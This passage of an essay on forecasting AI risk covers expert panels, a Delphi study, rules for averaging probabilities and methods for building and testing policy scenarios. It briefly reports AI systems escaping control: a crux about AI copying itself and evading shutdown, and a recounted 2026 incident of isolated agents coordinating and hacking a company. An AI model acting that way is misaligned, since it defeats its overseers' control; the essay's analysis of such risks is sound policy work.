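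The institute corrected the report and defended the question. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes. That is a good reason to ask about the votes, but not to leave out the simpler question. titotal suggests asking for people's own probabilities first, and then for a forecast of the panel's votes. A commenter on the post also objected that even the "slow" scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by 2030. Someone who expected less than that had no scenario to choose, so their answers may have shifted towards faster progress.

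In the panel's latest AGI forecast, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same announcement describes AGI as beating top human performance, which is a higher standard, and omits the cost limit. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming the panel does reach this agreement, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

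An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the result. That expert's overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, which is around 2057. The wording may push the date later still, because respondents who expect colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI have to forecast when those colleagues will agree that it exists, rather than when it is built.

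### Following the same people

The 2050 forecast covers only non-physical work, yet it is later than the 2047 forecast from AI Impacts, which covers every task. The two surveys used different questions and different people, so the difference between their medians is only weak evidence that experts have become more sceptical.

A fixed panel avoids part of this problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, whom the institute surveys alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement among them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Recruiting more experts would measure the disagreement more precisely without reducing each expert's uncertainty.

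In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases fit the finding in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that both groups had been too cautious about the previous 18 months.

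Following individuals also reveals changes that cancel out in the average. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level, so about a quarter made a large change while the average hardly moved. A weakness of panels is that people leave. Only 264 experts and superforecasters completed both surveys, about two-thirds of the 399 on the panel in 2025.

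### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Participants in the LEAP surveys answer alone. In a Delphi study, participants see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds. The responses are anonymous, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public. A review that Sarma and colleagues cite found 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024, in fields such as health care and manufacturing.

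A much larger one followed in late 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030.

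They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The first round was in September. In October and November, participants saw charts of the previous round's ratings, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, and could revise their answers.

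Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five that the panel considered most severe overall.

| Risk | Experts who said they knew about it | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
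| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Even with mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a strict licensing law. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore shows that the experts think some form of mitigation would help, but it doesn't identify which.

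The intervals show how much the average might have differed with other experts of the same kind, not how uncertain the risk itself is. They overlap so much that the order of the top five means little, and the average severity scores were also nearly identical, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Also, different people rated different risks. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, and all of them had named it as one of their subjects. Specialists may well be unusually worried about their own field. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only 20th by severity.

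Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates for separate risks into an overall probability of catastrophe, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and nobody on the panel estimated the combined probability. Treating 18 risks as independent, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, would give an 85% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Some of the risk categories also overlap, so a bioweapon designed with AI could count under two of them. Asking the experts for the probability of any AI catastrophe by 2030 would have shown whether their separate answers were consistent with their overall view.

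The panel also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. It rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable, developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies as the most responsible, and information, national security and finance as the most exposed sectors. Consensus on these ratings required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% to be exactly on it, although the supplement gives the second threshold as 50%. The difference matters most when the median is 5, because at least half of the answers must then be 5 anyway. The lower threshold could therefore explain part of the strong agreement about who is "extremely vulnerable".

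### Who stayed and who changed their mind

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Only 163 (20%) of the 826 people invited directly by the team or nominated by colleagues completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves or came through professional networks, so no response rate can be calculated for them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Nine participants worked at leading AI companies and 12 in government. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study.

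The paper gives the final ratings but not how far they moved between rounds, which is a serious gap for a Delphi study. Feedback can help people correct a misunderstanding or notice a good argument, but it can also make them move towards the majority view. Dropout can produce agreement without anyone changing their mind. If eight experts say 20% and two say 1%, the average is 16.2%. If the two dissenters leave, the average rises to 20% and all the remaining experts agree.

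The study's software also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged. Since the data are public, another researcher could compare the first-round answers of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed, and count how many ratings moved towards the median. In a new study, the analyst could ask everyone who revises a rating to name the comment that persuaded them. If they can't name one, that would suggest conformity.

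### A million deaths or $100 billion

The results depend heavily on what the study counted as a catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of more than $100 billion or comparable harm in another area, such as the global collapse of democracy. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* notes that the instructions were to use the highest level that any of them reached. The 21.5% is therefore the average probability of crossing at least one of ten thresholds, and readers can't tell how much of it involves mass death.

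Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as the same level equates one death with $100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute has used very different ratios in two other studies: the ninth LEAP survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and a panel of AI models, introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Study | Deaths | Or damage | Implied damage per death |
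|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| AI models, one of several levels | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| LEAP, "major harm event" | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

At the ratio used for the AI models, a million deaths would correspond to $2.2 trillion, 22 times the Delphi study's financial threshold, so that threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panelist who made a similar objection about a lower level of the scale: if 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each lost a year's work, the damage would exceed $1 million, even if AI were beneficial on the whole. Two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which the scale would class as a catastrophe but many governments would treat as a bad year for employment.

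Fraud is another example. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Over five years, losses at that rate would total about $105 billion. AI is not responsible for all of it, but ordinary crime comes close to the threshold if an expert adds up losses over the whole period. The scale doesn't specify whether to do that or to look for a single large event. Pilot testers had already noticed that the original threshold of $10 billion was too low, but raising it left a gap in the scale, and a loss of $50 billion now fits no level.

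In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 if it came at all. Together these imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, the experts' median was 0.3% by 2030. Recent panels can fairly be summarised as giving either a one-in-five or a one-in-300 chance of catastrophe, depending on how "catastrophe" is defined.

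An analyst can avoid most of this confusion by asking about deaths and money separately. A health ministry and a financial regulator need different numbers anyway.

### Combining the answers

The Delphi study's 21.5% is a mean, whereas the LEAP figures are medians, which is another reason they differ. Suppose five experts give an event probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 70%. Their mean is 19.6% and their median is 5%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, which converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* experts, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability. This gives 8.4%. A government that acts on any risk above 10% would act if its adviser used the mean, but not if the adviser used the median or the geometric mean of the odds.

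| Rule | Original answers | If the 70% were 99% | If the 1% were 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.6% | 25.4% | 19.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.4% | 16.2% | 2.2% |

The mean is the right rule if exactly one of the five experts understands the situation and each is equally likely to be that one. It gives weight to the possibility that the lone pessimist is right, which matters when the harm would be enormous. It also suits questions with several possible outcomes. The Delphi experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, and the means add up to 100, whereas the medians may not. But one person who misreads the question or exaggerates can determine most of the mean. In the example, a single expert contributes 14 of the 19.6 percentage points.

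The median protects against that, since the highest answer could be anything above 5% without changing it. This is sensible in a large survey where some people answer carelessly, but it also means ignoring good information. The median would still be 5% even if the two most worried experts were the only ones who had examined the system.

The geometric mean of odds uses every answer and treats evidence consistently. If all five experts learn something that doubles the odds of the event, the combined odds also double, raising the probability from 8.4% to 15.4%, whether the update comes before or after the answers are combined. The median is also consistent in this way. With the mean, updating first gives 26.2%, but combining first gives 32.8%. The geometric mean's weakness is that it is sensitive to extreme confidence. If one expert says 0.001% instead of 1%, the result falls by almost three-quarters,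 and if one says zero, the result is zero.

No averaging rule can make up for not knowing the experts' reasons. If two experts both start from 10%, and each has separate evidence that doubles the odds, both will say 18%, and all three rules will give 18%. Someone who knew about both pieces of evidence would say 31%. If the experts rely on the same evidence, 18% is correct. The analyst has to read the experts' explanations to tell these cases apart, which is a strong reason to collect them.

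It is best to choose the rule for which figure to report before seeing the answers, because I might otherwise be tempted to report whichever figure favours action. It is also best to publish every individual answer, so that others can apply a different rule.

 Any analyst who chooses the rule afterwards faces the same temptation.

Panels can now consist of AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute takes the median forecast of four leading models, which in September 2026 put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050 at 6%. The four forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% and were not independent of one another. The human experts on LEAP had said 2%. An analyst can easily put hundreds of questions to AI models, and so test how much a change of wording affects the answers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI models now equal or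 beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but Alexander considers it an open question how well this carries over to conditional forecasts, which policy advice usually needs.

### Bringing opponents together

Combining answers hides disagreement without explaining it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to reduce disagreement through discussion by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks, in four stages of deliberation. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

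Most of the disagreement about AI persisted. By the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* For a lesser catastrophe, the figures were 2.1% and 12%. The disagreement may have persisted because participants had to cover too many subjects to think hard about AI.

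A follow-up in April and May 2023 tested this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

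Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They looked for cruxes, which were mostly questions about whether an event would happen by 2030. The researchers scored each crux by its value of information, a measure the institute also used in its later work on conditional trees, and by how much its answer would narrow or widen the gap between the two groups.

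The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not explain the result well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately, and short-term forecasts do not explain it well either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, while the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. Yet the researchers expected the answer to narrow the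 gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The often-debated economic effects of AI were not a strong crux for either group.

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought that AI better than humans at almost all economically relevant thinking would probably exist by 2100 (90% among the sceptics, 88% among the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

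The two groups still disagreed about speed, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as it was for large mammals on most continents. Eight weeks of argument or a few test results are unlikely to change such general assumptions. The study had 11 people on each side, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is.

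Severin Field, who later interviewed the 25 researchers about automated AI research, examined whether differences in knowledge could explain the disagreement among experts. His survey of 111 AI professionals, published in 2025, found two broad outlooks. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, while others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from resources and from staying switched on. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas may make people worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them. The sceptics of 2023 studied the arguments for 80 hours and remained sceptics, which counts against the first explanation.

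People who disagree about the risk may still agree on policy. Several of the 2023 sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one participant saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance that most of humanity would die was 1% or 25%. A panel on the reporting rule should therefore rate the rule as well as the risk. If sceptics and concerned experts give the rule similar ratings, Congress doesn't have to wait for them to agree on whether AI will take over in 2045 or 2450.

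## Building scenarios and testing options against them

Experts who support the same reporting rule may be picturing different futures. Quarterly reports could serve officials well if AI keeps improving at its present pace, but could come too late if progress becomes ten times faster. An analyst can find out where an option works and where it fails by writing scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how events could go, and asking how each option would perform in each one.

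The analyst picks the decision, chooses the uncertain parameters that bear on it, gives each parameter a few possible values, removes inconsistent combinations, writes up a few of the remaining ones as scenarios, and tests the options against them. The last step is the purpose of the exercise, but a group can easily run out of time before reaching it, as Brundage's workshop group did in 2017.

### Choosing the parameters

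A parameter belongs on the list if nobody knows its value, the decision-maker can't set it, and a different value could change which option is best. Whether the decision-maker can set it depends on who they are. Congress, for example, has the option of passing a reporting law, while the Canadian government has to treat whether the United States has such a law as a parameter.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published an unusually full account of its choices in building scenarios. For the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the team listed 25 parameters and kept nine. It dropped those that worked mainly through another parameter or followed from one. A global recession, for example, would matter mostly by cutting investment and so delaying automated AI research, which was already on the list. Job losses would depend largely on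 how autonomous AI systems had become. Keeping all of these would have counted much the same uncertainty several times. Which parameters to keep still depends on the decision the scenarios are meant to inform, and a ministry redesigning unemployment insurance would put job losses first.

Each of the nine parameters was a yes-or-no question with a threshold. Automated AI research counted as achieved if AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times faster, whether or not a company used them that way. An international safety agreement needed at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China. Such definitions stop readers from interpreting the same parameter differently, but a single threshold can hide important differences. A quarterly report covers nine months of progress at the old pace if research runs three times faster, but 25 years if it runs a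 hundred times faster. An analyst studying the reporting rule would want at least three values for this parameter.

### When there are too many combinations

Two parameters with two values each give four scenarios, which fit in a simple grid. Corin Katzke's review of scenario methods for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, combines three possible dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine. Katzke thinks an analyst can reason through every combination for up to about four to six parameters. Beyond that, the task quickly becomes impractical. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625 combinations, which would take more than 18 years of nonstop work at one minute each.

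One way to handle a large number of combinations is to consider the parameters one at a time. Hua and Belfield did this in a study of EU competition law that Katzke describes. Their parameters allowed 486 combinations, so they mostly asked how well the law would work under each value separately. This is quick, but it misses effects that appear only in combination. For instance, most people worried about AI would rather have AGI in 20 years than in five, but someone who learned that AI was easy to make safe might prefer it sooner.

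Another approach is to check pairs of values instead of whole combinations. Ten parameters with five values each have only 1,125 pairs of values from different parameters, which take about 19 hours to check at a minute each. Every impossible pair rules out 390,625 combinations. Checking pairs misses contradictions that appear only when three values are combined, so the Centre for Future Generations also checked some triplets. Its nine yes-or-no parameters gave 512 combinations, and the four exclusion rules it published cut these to 210. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten main storylines. This family of methods is called morphological analysis, and the British government used it for its scenarios of AI in 2030.

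The rules for excluding scenarios deserve as much scrutiny as the scenarios themselves, because nobody will examine the futures they remove. One rule removed every world in which the US and China are in an escalating AI rivalry but AI has not automated AI research. The team considered this combination unrealistic, but it is logically possible. The rivalry counts as escalating if, for example, both governments have put more than $10 billion into the race, and they could do that out of fear or habit even if AI research had not been automated.

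Another rule removed worlds with no international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Those conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but both hold if it is Chinese. The rule therefore also removed futures in which China has a clear lead, which a European or American official would probably want to keep. The team left out other combinations because they seemed less useful to policymakers, not because they seemed unlikely, so a missing scenario is not necessarily improbable. Analysts can help readers by marking each exclusion as a contradiction, a forecast or a judgement of relevance.

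A third approach is to diagram how the parameters affect one another. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, maps 26 parameters that influence the chance of an existential catastrophe, each with its own sub-parameters. An analyst can then represent a policy as a change to one parameter and follow its effects through the diagram. Katzke considers this approach fragile because it depends on getting a lot of work right at the start, and because a simple diagram is unlikely to capture how such an unprecedented event would unfold.

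### Letting expert ratings sort the scenarios

In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, from the National Intelligence University in the US, tried to reduce a grid of 15,116,544 scenarios with a survey and an algorithm. The grid combined 14 parameters with three or four values each. They asked people from AI companies, universities, government and AI safety forums to rate every value separately for likelihood and for impact on security. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. A fast takeoff scored 88 out of 100 for impact and 45 for likelihood, while a slow one scored 20 for impact and 33 for likelihood.

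The researchers then paired the values and averaged their scores. AGI had a likelihood of 51 and a takeoff driven by competition had 55, so the pair received 53. After a consistency check, 1,120 pairs remained. An algorithm called k-means, which puts similar numbers in the same group, sorted them into four clusters. The user of this algorithm sets the number of clusters, so the data did not reveal that there are four futures. Finally, the researchers matched each value to the cluster where it scored highest and wrote a story for each cluster:

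- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, and advanced AI arrives after 2062.
- *Accelerating Change*: a few companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: general ability emerges from many connected AI systems, none of them very capable alone.
- *Emergence*: an arms race leads to a sudden takeoff before 2042.

These stories cover a useful range, and analysts choosing scenarios by discussion might have left out the third. But the averaging is seriously flawed. If AGI has a 51% chance and a competitive takeoff has a 55% chance, the average is 53%, while the chance of both can be anything from 6% to 51%, depending on how they are related. The ratings also weren't really probabilities, because the scores for three mutually exclusive timelines (under 20 years, 20 to 40, and over 40) add up to 151.

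The clustering has a similar problem. K-means grouped pairs by how alike their scores were, even if the events were unlikely to happen together. Two unrelated developments that both score 60 for impact and 50 for likelihood will end up in the same cluster. Much of the coherence of the four stories must therefore have come from the researchers who wrote them. Katzke argues more broadly that such scenarios predict only as well as the expert forecasts behind them, and these forecasts predate ChatGPT.

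It would be better to ask experts directly about combinations, such as how likely one company is to be far ahead if takeoff is fast. Fourteen parameters have too many combinations for one survey, but three parameters with three values each have only 27 pairs of values, which a patient expert could rate in an hour.

### A small set of contrasting futures

Most official bodies that write scenarios want a handful that differ sharply, so that a plan suited to one will show its weaknesses in another. The five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, and each has alternative endings. In "The Plateau", a company bets on one last enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investment collapses and cheap, modest AI spreads through daily life. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download,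 hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows.

The team sought feedback on the scenarios from 20 experts outside the AI industry. In the first draft, the arms race between the US and China led to acute conflict. Some of the experts thought a long, tense stand-off was also plausible, so the final version has both endings. The team decided not to give each scenario a probability because it wanted policymakers to think through all of them instead of picking the most likely one.

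Testing the reporting rule against three of these endings takes a few minutes and exposes two failures that a panel rating the rule from 1 to 5 might never have mentioned. Where investment collapses, the reports cost little and contain little news. In the cyberattack ending, the rule is nearly useless because the danger comes from altered copies of a model that no company controls any more. In "Silicon Blackmail", a few firms are so powerful that governments can't challenge them, so officials would receive accurate reports but be unable to act on them.

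Governments have begun to take part in such exercises. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), is close to an official scenario set, although its opinions are the two authors' and not the government's.

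The organisers used three parameters: how far AI capabilities have advanced by 2030 (five values), whether people can control the systems (two), and whether many developers, two or only one are at the frontier (three). These give 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its present level and becomes easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption; strengthen cyber defences |
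| AI is advanced but short of AGI, and mostly controllable | Economic upheaval; people gradually lose influence | Manage disruption; coordinate regulation |
| Two or more actors each control a superintelligence | War | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| One actor controls the only superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
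| Nobody can control a superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building it |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because governments neglect them. They skipped futures that stop at AGI because they expect superintelligence to follow almost at once. They included controllable superintelligence, although they think it highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

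They also assumed that less capable systems would be easier to control, so they left out futures in which AI falls short of AGI but is still uncontrollable. That omission now looks unfortunate because, as Chan and colleagues recount, in July 2026 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation coordinated with one another and hacked into the company Hugging Face. The second scenario mentions that people might lose control of some AI agents, but a security official would probably want a whole scenario about it.

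The table gives each scenario its own response, which is a sensible start, but testing the options also means filling in the other cells, which pair each response with the scenarios it was not designed for. Promoting adoption suits a stall, but in the second scenario it could speed up the gradual loss of human influence. For the third scenario, Cass-Beggs and da Mota also suggest bringing AI companies under democratic state control before they build superintelligence. If a government merged its companies to do this, it might pull far ahead of everyone else and bring about the fourth scenario. By contrast, an agreement not to build superintelligence would sacrifice fairly little in a stall, since nobody would be able to build it anyway. Filling in all 25 cells would show which responses are safe to begin now.

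### One path in detail

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a single story with two endings. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. After finishing an ending in which the race to build AI continues, they added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style.

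Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research so much that those trends are a poor guide, and the writers thought the pace could plausibly be five times slower or faster than they described. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

A detailed path can show how one development makes another matter more. In early 2026, the story's fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its own AI to make algorithmic progress 50% faster. A foreign rival that stole this AI could speed up its own research by nearly as much, yet the company's security is only typical of a fast-growing technology firm. A grid might have listed automation and security as separate parameters without anyone noticing the connection. The reporting rule also connects the two. If a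 government office collected every company's automation figures, a spy who obtained them would learn which company to steal from, so the draft law should say how officials must store the figures.

A story can also test a policy directly. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better. The group, which produced *AI 2027*, thinks many proposals fail this test. Suppose an analyst tries it on a rule requiring quarterly reports, assuming the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues consider possible. At that pace, each 13-week quarter contains as much progress as two and a half years do today. If the company needs two weeks to compile its report and officials need four to respond, more than another year's worth of progress will have occurred by then. To give the story a good ending, the analyst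 has to change the rule, perhaps by requiring a report within two days whenever AI's share of the research passes a set level.

The group's follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), describes a policy path that would delay superintelligence. A different standard applies to it than to *AI 2027*, because a recommended path can be worth describing even if governments probably won't take it. On the Lawfare podcast *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, Kokotajlo discussed having already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

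### Assuming an event and asking what follows

Chan and colleagues use a third format, with no characters, dates or endings, in their paper on the intelligence explosion. They review the evidence that one is possible, then assume it happens and ask what it would do to the world and what governments would wish they had prepared.

Some conclusions follow from the assumption almost regardless of the details. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make, deliver and administer every dose of a vaccine. Faster progress would therefore tend to favour the attacker in biology, so governments should build up medical countermeasures in advance. Governments have somewhat more hope of keeping up in cybersecurity, where attack and defence could both move at the speed of software. Laws, institutions and physical safeguards can take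 years to set up, so they also need to be in place beforehand.

This format is useful when experts disagree about how likely an event is. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 2% chance and someone who gives it 60% can both accept the reasoning about vaccines. But they will still disagree about how much to spend, and the analysis can't settle that. It can also make an option look better than it is, because preparations have downsides even if the event never happens. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed power to slow AI research, which could let a government hold back every company except its favourite, whether or not there is an intelligence explosion.

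| Format | How researchers made it | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small contrasting set (Özcan and colleagues; Cass-Beggs and da Mota) | Combined parameters, discarded most combinations, and consulted experts | Finding where an option fails | Discarded futures get no attention |
| One detailed path (*AI 2027*) | Wrote one period after another, informed by games and reviewers | Finding connections and practical obstacles | Almost certainly wrong in some details |
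| Conditional analysis (Chan and colleagues) | Assumed one event and traced its effects | Deciding what must be ready beforehand | Does not settle how much to spend |

### Why detail persuades

Suppose a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Every step sounds likely, but the chance that all eight happen is 0.8⁸, or 17%. Adding a ninth step at 80% would make the scenario more detailed but lower its probability to 13%.

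Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, but readers tend to feel that it does. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and people seem to judge how likely a story is partly by how well its parts explain one another.

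A well-written scenario about AI can seem more probable than a dry one. *Inference Magazine*'s review of *AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to win the reader over to its writers' beliefs. Kokotajlo, one of those writers, rejects the comparison with fiction. He told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, while he values the attempt simply to predict what will happen. But vivid details can make even a sincere forecast seem more probable than it is.

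The eight-step story can still be the best guess despite its low probability. In each of the next most likely paths, exactly one particular step fails, and each path has a probability of at most 4% if the chances of the other steps stay the same. The story is then four times as likely as any other path, but it still has an 83% chance of being wrong somewhere. A team can therefore call a scenario its most likely one without expecting it to happen.

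How much the 17% matters depends on which steps the advice relies on. If a recommendation for better security relies only on the first three, the relevant probability is 0.8³, or 51%, and the recommendation would be unaffected if the rest of the story were wrong. Scenario writers could mark the steps their advice relies on, but most don't. An analyst who wants to use someone else's scenario should therefore cross out every step the advice doesn't rely on.

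The usual reply to this objection is that a scenario is a test case and need not be likely. Engineers crash new cars head-on into barriers although most drivers will never have such a crash. Cass-Beggs and da Mota take this view when they ask readers to set aside whether the scenarios are likely and consider what would happen if they occurred. They argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan.

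I think the reply is right about finding weaknesses and incomplete about choosing what to do.

A weakness that appears in an improbable scenario is still real, and it may be easy to fix. If the fix is difficult, analysts have to weigh the harm in that scenario against the burden of the fix in all the others, so the scenario's probability matters again. This defence of improbable scenarios also works less well for *AI 2027*, which states that its goal is predictive accuracy.

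### Testing three options

Suppose Congress is choosing between three policies on automated AI research. It could wait. It could pass a flexible rule that requires companies to report quarterly, and more often as automation increases. Or it could pass a strict rule that also requires them to get approval before using a more capable system in their own research. The analyst has three scenarios, in which AI progress is fast, slow or stalled. In each scenario, every option gets a loss from 0 to 100 that combines the harm from AI with the cost of the policy. All the numbers are illustrative.

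| Option | Fast | Slow | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Flexible rule | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Strict rule | 20 | 25 | 40 |

No option is best in every scenario. The strict rule does best if progress is fast, the flexible rule if it is slow, and waiting if it stalls, because companies would then be seeking approvals needlessly.

One way to choose without probabilities is to look at regret, the difference between an option's loss in a scenario and the smallest loss that any option would have had there. The smallest losses are 20, 20 and 0. Subtracting them from each column gives:

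| Option | Fast | Slow | Stalled | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Flexible rule | 30 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Strict rule | 0 | 5 | 40 | 40 |

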